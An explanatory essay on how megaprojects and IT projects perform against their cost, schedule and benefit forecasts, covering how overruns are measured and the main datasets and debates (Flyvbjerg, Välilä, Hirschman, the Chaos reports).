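# The Track Record of Megaprojects and Large Plans, and What It Implies for Plans Directed by AI

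## Deciding what a plan promised and measuring how it turned out

A megaproject is a planned undertaking of exceptional size, such as a high-speed railway, a dam, a new fighter aircraft or a national computer system for health records. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) gives the definition most researchers repeat, which is a complex venture that typically costs a billion dollars or more, takes many years to develop and build, involves both public and private parties, and affects millions of people. Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor at Oxford, has assembled much of the data on how such ventures turn out, and much of the field either uses his numbers or disputes them. He estimated world spending on megaprojects at 6 to 9 trillion dollars a year, around 8% of global output. Most of these projects cost more than their promoters said, open later and bring in less.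 Yet the Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb and the Apollo programme put people on the moon. Any guess about how a plan directed by an AI system would fare has to start from this record, which depends heavily on how people measure it.

The billion-dollar threshold for megaprojects is only a convention. Locatelli (2018), in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, notes that a $100 million project already counts as one in some settings, and that some researchers would rather set the threshold relative to a country's GDP. The category is also broad, and Flyvbjerg's list includes the Olympics, particle accelerators, corporate mergers and the supply chains of large retailers. Some of the best data come from projects that are not megaprojects. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*,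 collected 5,392 information technology projects with an average estimated cost of $6.6 million. Such evidence applies to a billion-dollar plan only to the extent that large and small projects go wrong in the same ways, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

### Three usual tests and a fourth

Researchers usually judge a project by cost, time and benefits. A cost overrun is the actual cost divided by the estimated cost, minus one, with inflation removed. If the ratio is 1.8, the overrun is 80%, but some papers print the ratio itself under the heading "cost overrun", which can mislead readers. Researchers calculate delay the same way. Flyvbjerg counts from the decision to build until the project is in operation, so a dam that was planned to take ten years but took fourteen and a half was 45% late.

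Benefits are harder to measure than costs. A benefit shortfall is the gap between the use or value that planners forecast and what the project delivered. Researchers often count users, such as passengers in the first year, because they can't get better figures. A shortfall measures the error in a forecast, but judging whether the project was worth having requires the benefit-cost ratio, which is the present value of the benefits divided by the present value of the costs. Present value counts sums due in later years for less than the same sums today. Suppose planners forecast a ratio of 3, but costs turn out 50% higher than forecast and benefits 20% lower. The ratio drops to 3 × 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or 1.6, so the project missed both forecasts but is still worth more than it cost. If the forecast ratio had been 1.5, the same errors would have reduced it to 0.8, and the project would not have been worth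 building.

Sydney's light rail line, which runs from the harbour through the city centre, has estimated benefits about equal to its cost. *The rise of megaprojects* (Terrill, Emslie and Moran, 2020), a report for the Australian think tank the Grattan Institute, records that in 2013 the state government expected the line to cost A$1.6 billion and bring benefits of A$4 billion, a ratio of 2.5. The line cost about A$3.1 billion, and the latest published estimate of its benefits, from 2015, is A$3 billion. If those figures are right, the ratio is just under 1.

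Few megaprojects pass all three tests. Flyvbjerg estimates that about one in ten meets its budget, one in ten its schedule and one in ten its forecast benefits, and he multiplies these to conclude that one in a thousand meets all three. That calculation assumes the three results are independent, which they aren't. Projects that exceed their budgets typically exceed their schedules too, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out in their IT study. So the true share is probably higher than one in a thousand, though it can't be higher than one in ten if his starting figures are right.

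A fourth test is whether the project reached its goal at all, which it can do even if it fails the other three. The Channel Tunnel went 80% over its construction budget, earned half the revenue its promoters had forecast and lost its investors a great deal of money, but trains have run through it between Britain and France ever since. The Manhattan Project cost many times its early estimates but produced the bomb. Conversely, *A Hetero-functional Graph Theory Perspective of Engineering Management of Mega-Projects* (2025) notes that a few projects have finished on time and within budget, then failed as soon as they went into operation.

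Saying that a plan "held" can therefore mean either that the project kept to its estimates or that it reached its goal, and people confuse the two without noticing. Nine in ten megaprojects go over budget, but that doesn't mean nine in ten fail to produce a working railway or aircraft. Nor is the success of the moon landing evidence that budget estimates are reliable.

How much weight each test deserves depends partly on what one cares about. *Reducing the gap between cost estimates and outturns for major infrastructure projects*, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, argues for looking more at benefits over a project's whole life and less at the lowest capital cost. That seems reasonable, provided the goal is written down beforehand. The Sydney Opera House ran 1,400% over its budget, and few Australians now regret building it, but if admirers can choose the goal afterwards, almost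 any finished building will count as a success.

### One final cost, three overruns

A baseline is the estimate that a researcher compares with the outcome, and a large project usually has several to choose from. In an invented example, with all figures in the prices of a single year, a minister announces a railway at £1.0 billion based on a sketch. Three years later, parliament approves it on a business case of £1.6 billion. After ground surveys and bidding, the government signs contracts that bring the expected total to £2.0 billion. By the time the line opens, it has cost £2.4 billion.

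| Baseline | Estimate | Overrun at a final cost of £2.4bn |
|---|---|---|
| First public figure | £1.0bn | 140% |
| Decision to build | £1.6bn | 50% |
| Contract award | £2.0bn | 20% |

Each of these percentages is arithmetically correct, so a newspaper could print the first and the builder could print the last in its brochure.

In real projects, the gap between overruns measured from different estimates can be wider. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) examines two Dutch railways. The Betuweroute, a freight line running inland from the port of Rotterdam, finished 12.7% above the estimate at the formal decision to build in 1996. But Cantarelli and colleagues judge that the government had in effect committed itself in 1992, and the overrun against that year's estimate was 64.6%. For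 HSL-South, the Dutch part of the high-speed line from Paris to Amsterdam, the corresponding overruns were 110% and about 404%.

Choosing a late baseline can make an overrun look like a saving. London won the 2012 Olympics on an estimate of £2.4 billion, which later rose to £9.3 billion. Against the higher figure, the government reported the Games as "under budget", with an expected saving of £476 million. *Cost overruns* (Invernizzi, Locatelli and Brookes, 2018) uses this case to argue that nobody should quote an overrun without naming the baseline.

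Specialists have argued over which baseline is right. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, a much-cited study of 258 transport projects, measured overruns from the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked that study, partly on the ground that its baseline inflates the overruns, and recommended using the budget at contract award. Their argument has some merit, because the design is mostly settled by then, so the estimate and the final bill describe roughly the same project. An earlier estimate may be for a different railway from the one that was built.

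Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the right baseline depends on the question. They wanted to know whether decision-makers had good information when they approved a project, which an estimate made after the decision can't show. They agree that contract award is the right baseline for judging how well contractors deliver. In the invented railway example, the 20% overrun is a fair measure of the builders' performance, while the 50% overrun is the relevant figure for parliament, which approved £1.6 billion and paid £2.4 billion. The two camps therefore disagree less about baselines than the tone of the exchange suggests, although they also have a separate disagreement about why estimates are too low.

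The harder problem is that the formal decision to build may come late, as it did in the Netherlands. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors accept this, and say that if anything it makes their published overruns too small. The Grattan Institute's 2020 report starts instead from the first cost that Australian governments gave the public. Measured that way, actual costs exceeded promised costs by 21% over two decades. The third of projects that politicians announced before they were ready to commit formally produced more than three quarters of the overruns. For someone weighing a plan that is up for approval, the estimate at the decision to build is the natural default baseline, because that is the decision they face. If an announcement has already made withdrawal unthinkable, the announced figure is the better baseline.

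Even experts can confuse the baselines from which overruns are measured. Terrill, Coates and Danks (2016), in *Cost overruns in Australian Transport Infrastructure Projects*, found an average overrun of 24% across 542 completed road and rail projects, of which 15 percentage points arose before the main contract and 9 after it. They compared the 9% with Flyvbjerg's much higher international averages, believing that those were also measured from contract award. Flyvbjerg's averages are measured from the decision to build, so the comparison made Australia's record look better than it should have.

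### Inflation, scope and whose money

Once evaluators have fixed the baseline, they have to adjust for inflation. Invernizzi and colleagues calculate that at 3% a year, prices rise by 34% in ten years. A project that used exactly the labour and concrete its planners expected would therefore show a 34% overrun if a bill from the tenth year were compared with an estimate in first-year prices. The choice of price index also affects the result. The Australian study of 2016 used an index of construction prices. If construction prices rise 5% a year and consumer prices 3%, a ten-year project that is exactly on budget when adjusted for construction prices is about 21% over budget when adjusted for consumer prices.

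The estimate and the outcome should also cover the same thing. For the Channel Tunnel, Locatelli cites a cost increase of 59% for the tunnel alone and 69% with related projects, while Flyvbjerg gives 80%. In Melbourne, the business case for the West Gate Tunnel, a road tunnel, gave a headline benefit-cost ratio of 1.3 for a package that included a freeway upgrade elsewhere. The ratio for the tunnel alone was 1.1.

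Subtracting the cost of every change of scope would understate a project's overrun. An extra station adds cost but also adds passengers, so it's fair to adjust for it. If engineers find that the tunnel needs a thicker lining to work as promised, the first estimate left something out, and the added cost belongs in the overrun. Terrill, Coates and Danks make much the same distinction, and cite earlier work on Australian projects in which substantive changes of scope explained only 11% of overruns. Managers can also stay within a budget by building less, which readers can't detect from the cost figure alone.

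Whether a project ran over its budget also depends on whose costs are counted. If a builder's costs run over, the builder bears the loss under a fixed-price contract and the owner pays only the agreed price, but under a contract that reimburses costs, the owner bears the overrun. Invernizzi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state whose cost they mean and what end point they use. For an unfinished project, the best available figure is the money spent so far plus an estimate of the rest, so it is still partly a forecast.

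### Projects that never finished

A cancelled project has no final cost, so most studies of overruns leave it out. The IT study excludes such projects and notes that including them would make the record worse. This exclusion can remove many projects. Of the 836 Australian road and rail projects that Terrill, Coates and Danks tracked between 2001 and 2015, 294 were never completed, and 146 of those dropped out after being listed as "committed" or "under construction".

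When officials drop a weak proposal before committing money to it, their appraisal has worked, and Terrill and colleagues think that Australia cancels too few projects. Abandoning a half-built project is a failure, because the money has been spent and the goal is unmet. Suppose a government approves ten projects at £1.0 billion each. Eight open at £1.2 billion each, and it abandons the other two after spending £0.6 billion on each. A study of only the completed projects will report an overrun of 20%. But the government has spent £10.8 billion on eight working projects, or £1.35 billion each, which is 35% more than it expected. It is therefore sensible to report the share of approved projects that were finished alongside the overrun on those projects.

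Some proposals fit neither label. Italy set up a company in the 1980s for a planned bridge across the Strait of Messina, and detailed designs followed in the 1990s. The project was cancelled in 2006 but was back on the political agenda within a decade.

### When the average and the typical project disagree

Researchers also have to choose how to summarise a set of overruns. Suppose five projects of equal size have overruns of −10%, −5%, 0%, 5% and 210%. The median, or middle value, is zero, so the typical project hit its budget. The mean is 40%, so the five together cost 40% more than planned. The median suits a sponsor with one ordinary project, but a treasury that has to pay for all five should budget for the mean.

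Something close to this happened in the IT data. The mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8 and the median was 1.0, so about half the projects came in at or below their estimates while the average overrun was 80%. These figures give a small project the same weight as a large one. The most extreme case was a software customisation budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

The summary also depends on which projects are in the set. Only 34% of the 542 Australian projects had an overrun, so the median project had none, even though the mean was 24%. The same researchers gathered figures by hand for a second set of 51 larger projects, of which 65% had an overrun, with a mean of 52%. The 542-project dataset has weaknesses that lower its figures. It has pre-contract costs for only 57% of projects, and the researchers excluded any recorded overrun above 520% as a probable error. Flyvbjerg and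 colleagues objected strongly to this exclusion, since genuine extremes are a large part of what a study of overruns is meant to find. Removing the fifth of the invented projects as a suspected error would lower the mean from 40% to −2.5%.

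## The record of infrastructure and energy projects

In the 1990s Flyvbjerg looked for figures on how often large projects meet their estimates, and found that nobody had collected enough data to tell. Earlier researchers had studied single cases or a few dozen projects, and their results conflicted. He and his colleagues took four years to assemble a sample large enough for statistical analysis. It has since grown into a private database of more than 20,000 projects, and many claims about the record of megaprojects are based on some version of it.

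### The first 258 projects

In 2002, Flyvbjerg and colleagues published a study of roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. The projects were finished between 1927 and 1998 and were worth about $90 billion in total, with individual costs ranging from $1.5 million to $8.5 billion. In 86% of cases, construction cost more than the estimate made at the decision to build, and the average overrun was 28% after adjusting for inflation.

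That average depends heavily on the mix of projects, because 167 of the 258 were roads. Roads ran over by 20% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34% and railways by 45%, so a sample with more railways would have had a higher average. Differences between Europe and North America were small enough to be due to chance. Railways elsewhere, in ten developing countries and Japan, ran over by 65% on average.

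The researchers took every project for which they could get figures, 343 in all, rather than a random sample. They then rejected 85, mostly because the "final" cost dated from before the project was finished or because they couldn't verify the data. They think this method makes the record look better than it is, since managers with embarrassing overruns have reasons to withhold their accounts. That's plausible, although auditors also tend to look hardest at projects that have gone badly, which would make the record look worse.

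### From 258 projects to 22,000

By 2023, when Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner published *How Big Things Get Done*, the database had grown to more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, including dams, power stations, Olympic Games and computer systems. According to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of the book, 91.5% of the projects went over budget, over schedule or both, and the mean cost overrun was 62%.

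The 91.5% includes many projects that finished late but kept to their budgets. Gardner said in an interview with Mind Tools (2023) that just under half of the projects came in on budget. Hubbard, Budzier and Leed, in *How to Measure Anything in Project Management*, use a newer edition with 19,746 projects, of which 48.0% were on budget and 8.7% were both on budget and on time, so 39% kept to their budgets but finished late. In the 2002 sample, only 14% had kept to their budgets. The difference probably comes from the mix of projects rather than better estimating, because the newer editions include many kinds of project besides transport, such as information technology, where the typical project meets its budget.

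The most striking figure is the share of projects that met their forecasts of cost, time and benefits together. The book puts it at 0.5%, Hubbard and colleagues at 0.4%, and the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) at 0.5% for the latest edition. This is also the least secure figure, because none of these sources gives the number of projects with data on all three measures, and that number may be small. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) used an edition of 2,062 projects, of which only 327, or 16%, had figures for both cost and benefits. If the same share holds for the 19,746, about 3,100 projects have benefit data, and 0.4% of those is about 12 projects. If the 0.4% refers to all 19,746, it comes to 79 projects, but that calculation counts every project without benefit data as a failure.

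The drop from 8.7% to 0.4% also looks doubtful. It means that fewer than one in twenty of the projects that were on budget and on time also delivered their benefits. Yet Hubbard and colleagues report that actual benefits average 92% of forecast, and that one project in twenty exceeds its forecast by more than half. If benefits vary that much, far more than one in twenty should reach 100% of forecast. Missing data seem a likelier explanation than on-time projects being unusually bad at attracting users. It is safest to conclude from the 0.5% only that few projects are known to have met all three forecasts.

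Some smaller samples have better data on cost, construction time and traffic. *Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?* (2016) records estimated and actual figures for all three across 95 Chinese roads and railways.

Outsiders can't settle the question by examining the data, because the database is closed. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, complains that researchers keep repeating results that can't be independently tested, and asks the database's owners to list the projects in it, as some older studies did. The owners also have a commercial interest. Alexander Budzier, one of Hubbard's co-authors, runs Oxford Global Projects, a firm that advises governments on large projects and supplies forecasts from these data. This doesn't show that the figures are wrong, but it makes checks against other data more valuable.

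### Overruns by type

An average that includes solar farms and software is of little use to someone planning a railway, so the table gives benchmarks by project type. The figures come from one of several editions, which differ by a few percentage points. An overrun of 50% or more counts as extreme.

| Project type | Mean cost overrun | Share with an extreme overrun | Mean overrun in the extreme group |
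|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 3% | 50% |
| Wind power | 8% | 0% | – |
| Roads | 25% | 14% | 111% |
| Rail | 42% | 31% | 111% |
| Dams | 90% | 36% | 240% |
| Nuclear power | 117% | 53% | 205% |
| Olympic Games | 156% | 79% | 192% |

For the 2023 edition, Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* gives mean cost overruns of 120% for nuclear plants, 75% for dams, 13% for wind and 1% for solar. Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* reproduces long extracts from the book, which give 157% for the Olympics and 238% for nuclear waste storage, the highest of all. The ranking is much the same in every edition. The figure for dams varies most between editions, and Flyvbjerg and Bester give it as 85% in their text but 96% in their table.

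Most of these project types have what statisticians call a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more common than under the bell-shaped normal curve. Extreme overruns account for nearly all of the average. In the table, 36% of dams ran over by an average of 240%, which contributes 86 of the 90 points in the mean. The other 64% must therefore have run over by an average of only about 6%. For nuclear plants, the extreme group contributes 109 of the 117 points, and the remaining plants averaged about 18%. A government that adds 90% to its dam budget will probably have set aside far too much, and if it hasn't, it may well have set aside far too little. Boston's Big Dig, which replaced an elevated motorway with a tunnel, was one of the extreme cases. Flyvbjerg, in an essay for the Cato Institute, puts its overrun at 220%.

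Solar, wind and fossil-fuel plants, transmission lines and roads are the exceptions, with few extreme overruns. Flyvbjerg credits their modularity, meaning that they are built from many near-identical units.

The Olympic figures rest on few cases. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier, 2016) found usable data for 19 of the 30 Games held from 1960 to 2016, and all 19 went over the budgets in their bids. The cost figures exclude roads, airports and hotels, which often cost more than the Games themselves. The mean overrun was 156%, but it would be about 125% without Montreal's 720% in 1976. Overruns fell from 166% to 51% after the International Olympic Committee began a programme to pass knowledge from one host to the next. However, the 51% appears to be a median, so the 289% overrun at Sochi in 2014 barely affects it.

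### Checks from outside the database

The best comparison of energy projects comes from Boston University, where Benjamin Sovacool, Hanee Ryu and colleagues built a dataset of 662 projects in 83 countries, completed between 1936 and 2024 and worth $1.358 trillion. As Hurley reports for the university, more than 60% of the projects went over budget, the average cost overrun was 40%, and the average delay was almost two years. Nuclear plants did worst, with an average cost overrun of 102.5%, or $1.56 billion. Solar farms and transmission lines did best, often finishing early or under budget, and wind farms also did well.

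Two teams, each with its own data, put nuclear plants at roughly double their estimated cost and solar farms at about their estimate. Both teams probably counted some of the same nuclear plants, because the world has built so few, but if those figures are wrong, the teams would still have had to make the same mistakes independently to agree this closely. They differ on gas. Sovacool's team lists gas-fired plants among the types with significant overruns, along with hydrogen and carbon capture, while in Flyvbjerg's data fossil-fuel plants finish close to budget, at 16% over.

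The Boston team also found that the risk of overruns rises markedly above a capacity of 1,561 megawatts, about that of one very large reactor. The plants above this threshold are mostly of types that are prone to overruns anyway, so the finding may not reflect a general rule about size.

Chapman's own study of roads found smaller overruns than the 20% average from 2002. He used only public data, covered all 138 major road schemes that England's national roads agency completed between 2001 and 2016, and listed every scheme. For the 134 with cost figures, the median overrun was 2.4% and the mean 10.4%, and 42% of schemes came in at or under budget. Total underspending exceeded total overspending, so the agency stayed within its overall budget. The median result improved from an 11% overrun in the first eight years to a 6% saving in the last eight. Flyvbjerg and Bester had tested for improvement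 over time in their international data and found none.

It is unclear how far the English results apply to megaprojects, because the English schemes were smaller. The median scheme cost £21 million and the largest £489 million. Within that range the bigger schemes did better, and ten of the eleven with budgets of £150 million or more finished under budget. The figures do show that a competent agency that repeatedly builds the same kind of project can estimate its costs accurately.

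### Two railways without a final cost

None of these averages includes the two best-known high-speed railways now under construction in the English-speaking world, because neither has a final cost. In 2008 California's rail authority estimated that a line linking Los Angeles and San Francisco would cost about $33 billion. In 2019 the governor announced that the state would complete only the 171 miles between Merced and Bakersfield, in the Central Valley, for an estimated $23 billion. According to the book extracts in Friedemann, the remaining track would cost roughly $80 billion more. The total is about three times the 2008 estimate, though some of the increase is inflation.

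Britain's HS2 high-speed railway was to run from London to the north of England. In early 2023, Flyvbjerg and Gardner put its cost at more than $100 billion. Later that year, the government dropped the section north of Birmingham.

Both governments have shortened their lines as costs rose, which makes any eventual overrun hard to measure. If California stopped at Bakersfield after spending $30 billion, it would have spent less than the 2008 estimate, but the railway would reach neither of the cities it was meant to connect.

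### Forecasts of passengers and traffic

Flyvbjerg and Bester measured benefits as well as costs. They usually measured benefits by comparing the use planners forecast for the first year with actual use. Railways carried 34% fewer passengers than forecast, tunnels fell 19% short and dams 11%. Roads came close to their forecasts, falling 4% short. Bus rapid transit, in which buses run in their own lanes, fell 58% short, but that figure is based on only four projects.

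Across all projects, benefits averaged only 6% below forecast, which Flyvbjerg and Bester concede one could call surprisingly good for economic prediction. But two thirds of the projects with benefit data were roads, so the average mostly describes roads. For a railway, the 34% average shortfall among rail projects is a better guide.

Flyvbjerg and Bester argue that projects with a weak first year tend to stay weak, in response to critics who say the first year is a poor guide because use often builds up slowly. For example, more than five years after opening, the Channel Tunnel carried 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year, and it had still not caught up after twenty years. In response to the objection that a railway brings wider benefits, such as higher land values along the route, they argue that these must be roughly proportional to traffic, so a forecast that exaggerates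 traffic also exaggerates the wider benefits. This argument holds for the size of the error, but it doesn't establish how large the wider benefits are.

### Whether the projects were worth building

Underestimating costs and overestimating benefits both inflate the benefit-cost ratio used to justify a project. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that planners typically overstate the ratio by 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project, and that such appraisals are "worse than worthless" because decision-makers trust them.

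This can be checked against their own averages. Rail projects cost 1.40 times their estimates and delivered 0.66 times their forecast benefits, so the actual benefit-cost ratio was 0.66 ÷ 1.40, or 47%, of the forecast ratio. The forecast was therefore 2.12 times the actual ratio, an overstatement of 112%. The last column below shows the result of the same calculation for each project type.

| Project type | Actual ÷ estimated cost | Actual ÷ forecast benefit | Overstatement of benefit-cost ratio |
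|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 29% |
| Buildings | 1.36 | 0.99 | 37% |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 38% |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 | 45% |
| Tunnels | 1.36 | 0.81 | 68% |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 112% |
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 120% |
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 | 0.42 | 236% |

Four of the eight project types fall below the claimed range, including roads, which make up more than half of the projects with cost data. The top of the range depends on a handful of bus schemes, and without them "between 30% and 120%" would describe the table better. Calculating the ratio for each project and then averaging the ratios could give higher numbers than dividing one average by another, but most of the projects lack one of the two figures.

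In 2024 Timo Välilä, an economist at the European Investment Bank, objected that the published data include errors in forecasts but not the monetary value of the benefits. The data show that projects were more expensive and less used than expected, but without the value of the benefits nobody can tell whether a project was worth having.

Välilä also lists the conditions under which these figures would measure the error in a proper benefit-cost ratio, and few real projects come close to meeting them. The project would have to cost nothing to run, or have running costs equal to its wider benefits. Use would have to stay at its first-year level, or grow just fast enough to offset the discounting of later years. Benefits would have to rise in proportion to the number of users, and market prices would have to reflect the true costs to society.

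He then ran a simulation to see whether errors of the observed size necessarily make projects' costs exceed their benefits. His average project costs 43% more than forecast and attracts 17% less use throughout its 25-year life. For each of 1,000 draws, he randomly varied the discount rate (the annual percentage by which the calculation marks down later benefits) between 4% and 10%, and the forecast first-year benefits between 10% and 50% of the forecast construction cost. The project had a positive net value in 87.5% of draws, and in 51% when he used the much larger errors of the bus schemes.

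The result depends almost entirely on that last assumption. A project that costs 43% more than forecast and delivers 17% less benefit still breaks even if its forecast benefit-cost ratio was at least 1.72 (1.43 ÷ 0.83). In the middle of Välilä's range, with first-year benefits at 30% of cost and a discount rate of 7%, the forecast ratio is about 3.5, so most of his hypothetical projects had plenty of room for error. If first-year benefits instead range from 5% to 25% of cost, about half of the projects lose money. Välilä grants that first-year benefits may well be below 10% of cost for large, long-lived projects, and he doesn't offer the 87.5% as an estimate of how many real projects pay off. But he does show that the forecast errors alone don't imply losses, which is enough to rebut Flyvbjerg and Bester's stronger statements.

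Chapman's English roads come closest to a real test, because the agency recalculates each scheme's benefit-cost ratio in money terms one or five years after opening. The median forecast ratio was 4.3 and the median result was 2.9. The median forecast was therefore about 48% too high, which is more than the 29% for roads in the table and roughly at the lower end of Flyvbjerg and Bester's range. Even so, 93% of the schemes had benefits at least equal to their costs, and 69% had benefits at least twice their costs. Both sides were therefore right about English roads, since the appraisals were badly inflated but nearly all the roads were still worth building.

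The evidence is limited because the agency evaluated its own schemes, and because a ratio calculated in the first or fifth year still depends on a forecast for later decades. Chapman's conclusion that his data show no sign of systematic bias in planning is also hard to accept, since two thirds of the schemes fell short of their forecast ratios and the average shortfall was statistically significant. His conclusion fits his cost figures much better than his benefit figures.

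Based on the averages in the table, a road needs a forecast benefit-cost ratio of about 1.3 to break even, a railway 2.1 and a dam 2.2. Individual projects can do worse than average, so one that exceeds its threshold can still fail to break even. A railway with a forecast ratio of 1.5 will probably cost more than it is worth, unless there is reason to think its forecasters did better than usual.

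### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that bad estimates can do some good. In his view, people underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve them. The first error gets the project started. By the time trouble arrives, they are too committed to stop, and they find solutions and benefits that nobody had foreseen. Hirschman described a "hiding hand" that conceals the difficulties from planners, who would have rejected a worthwhile project if they had known its true costs.

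Flyvbjerg has tested this by asking whether benefits exceed their forecasts by as much as costs do. Sometimes they do. The light railway between Karlsruhe and Bretten in Germany cost 78% more than planned, but its benefits were 158% above forecast. Denmark's Great Belt road bridge ran 45% over budget and attracted 90% more traffic than expected. But in about 80% of the projects, the extra benefits didn't make up for the extra cost. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) reports that, across the 327 projects with figures for both, costs averaged 53% above estimate and benefits 11% below forecast. So on average people overestimate benefits, the opposite of what Hirschman supposed.

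This refutes Hirschman's claim about what usually happens. It is less clear that it refutes his claim that ignorance can start worthwhile projects, for much the same reason that Välilä gives. Suppose a dam will cost £1.5 billion and bring benefits of £2 billion, but the planners believe it will cost £1 billion. The cost runs over by 50%, the benefits are as forecast, and the dam counts as evidence against Hirschman under Flyvbjerg's test, even though it was worth building. If ministers would have approved the dam at £1.5 billion, the low estimate made no difference, but if they would have rejected it at that price, the country got a worthwhile dam because of the mistake. Comparing forecasts with outcomes cannot distinguish these two cases, because nobody records what ministers would have done with an accurate figure.

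Flyvbjerg's better reply is that a government with several proposals tends to pick the one that looks best on paper, and a proposal can look best because its promoters have understated its costs the most. Some projects chosen this way take money from an honestly costed project that would have done more good. Hirschman considered one project at a time, so his account leaves out this loss.

The Sydney Opera House is the obvious case in his favour. The judges of the design competition chose Jørn Utzon's sketches before anyone had worked out how the curved roof shells would stand up, and Utzon hadn't consulted an engineer. Construction took fourteen years instead of the expected five and cost fifteen times the estimate. The state government probably wouldn't have started if it had known. Budzier, who counts the building as a disaster on cost and time in his own data, told the Project Management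 Institute that it has helped to redefine the city and brought it lasting economic value. But the project ended Utzon's career, and according to strategy+business the building isn't well suited to opera.

Flyvbjerg answers that people remember the projects that were rescued and forget the ones that failed. In 1986 Japan began building Monju, a reactor meant to generate power and produce fuel for other reactors. A fire shut it down in 1995, and an attempt to cover up the accident kept it closed for years. Inspectors later found maintenance flaws in some 14,000 components. Monju's builders had also underestimated the project's difficulty and committed far too much to stop easily. By the time the government gave up in 2016, it had spent $12 billion, and the plant had never gone into full operation.

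## The record of information technology projects

Computer projects have a worse reputation than railway projects, and much of that reputation comes from the Chaos reports of the Standish Group, an American research firm. The first report, published in 1994, counted only 16% of software projects as successful. The 2020 edition counted 31% as successful, 50% as "challenged" and 19% as complete failures. Consultants and academics have long quoted such figures as proof that software is in crisis.

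The figures depend on a strict definition of success. Until 2015, a project counted as successful only if it finished on budget, on time and with everything in its specification. A project that delivered a good system a month late was classed as "challenged", and the 84% failure rate cited for 1994 includes such projects as well as those that delivered nothing.

Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects and got results that bore no resemblance to how those projects had gone. They object that the definitions measure only the accuracy of estimates, and only in one direction. A project forecast to cost €2 million passes on cost if it comes in at €1 million, even though the estimate was badly wrong. A firm can therefore raise its success rate by padding its estimates, while an honest forecaster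 looks incompetent because its projects finish above the estimate as often as below it. An average across many firms means little, because nobody knows how much the estimates were padded.

In 2015 Standish replaced its test of delivered scope with one centred on the customer, according to *Key Lessons from Standish's 2015 Chaos Report* (2015). The change was sensible, since a system can match its specification and still leave the customer unhappy, but it means success rates from before and after 2015 measure different things.

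### Where the 5,392 projects came from

Recording how far each project missed its estimate is more informative, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues did this in their 2022 study. They asked 367 firms for project records, and 29 agreed. Some of these were software suppliers or consultancies with many clients, so the 29 firms provided data on 2,739 projects at 872 firms. The other 2,653 projects belonged to 104 US federal agencies, which must report estimated and actual costs to the White House budget office. The researchers obtained those reports through freedom of information requests.

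The projects finished between 2002 and 2014, and 4,677 of them had both an estimate and an actual cost. The estimate came from the final business case, so the baseline is close to the decision to build. Only 8% of the firms took part, and those that did all kept formal records, so the projects in the sample probably went better than average. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects, which is a large omission if Standish's 19% is anywhere near right.

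These projects were mostly small. The median cost estimate was $0.7 million and the largest was $593.5 million, but one project ended up costing $8.7 billion, about 15% of all the money spent on the projects in the sample. The data describe software built by people, since they predate AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little human direction.

### One project in ten accounts for the overrun

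Government projects had a higher mean cost ratio than private ones (2.1 against 1.4), but their medians were almost the same (1.0 and 0.9). Across the whole sample, the mean of 1.8 was well above the median of 1.0 because 495 projects cost more than twice their estimates.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the ratios of actual to estimated cost in these projects fit a power law, in which each doubling of the ratio cuts the number of projects above it by the same proportion. The curve starts at a ratio of 2.0 and has an exponent of 2.3. Among projects that at least double in cost, the chance of exceeding x times the estimate is (x ÷ 2) to the power −1.3. The power is 1.3 rather than 2.3 because the published exponent describes the density of projects at each ratio, and adding up all the projects beyond x reduces the exponent by one. The chance that a project in this group exceeds ten times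 its estimate is therefore 5 to the power −1.3, or about 12%.

| Cost exceeds estimate by a factor of | Share of projects that at least doubled | Share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 41% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.07% |

The last column gives the 495 projects in the tail as a share of all 4,677 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report the tail as 26.5% of observations but don't name the base. The base is probably the projects that went over budget by any amount, since 495 is 26.5% of about 1,870 and the researchers first fitted their curve to ratios above 1.0.

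The averages support this reading. On the fitted curve, projects in the tail cost an average of 8.7 times their estimates. If there are 495 of them, the other 4,182 must have cost about 0.99 times their estimates on average, which is close to the median of 1.0. If the tail held 26.5% of all 4,677 projects, it would raise the overall mean to at least 2.3, well above the recorded 1.8. So about a tenth of the projects account for the entire average overrun, and the rest came in on budget as a group.

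The 12% is approximate. When the researchers refitted the curve to random resamples of their data, the exponent typically moved by about 0.2 in either direction, which would put the chance between about 8% and 17%. The curve also understates the worst cases, because the real projects lie above it beyond a ratio of ten.

A power law also implies that the worst case gets worse as projects accumulate. With this exponent, the largest overrun should be about six times as large in a sample with ten times as many projects. A firm whose worst project so far cost three times its estimate therefore knows little about how bad the next one could be.

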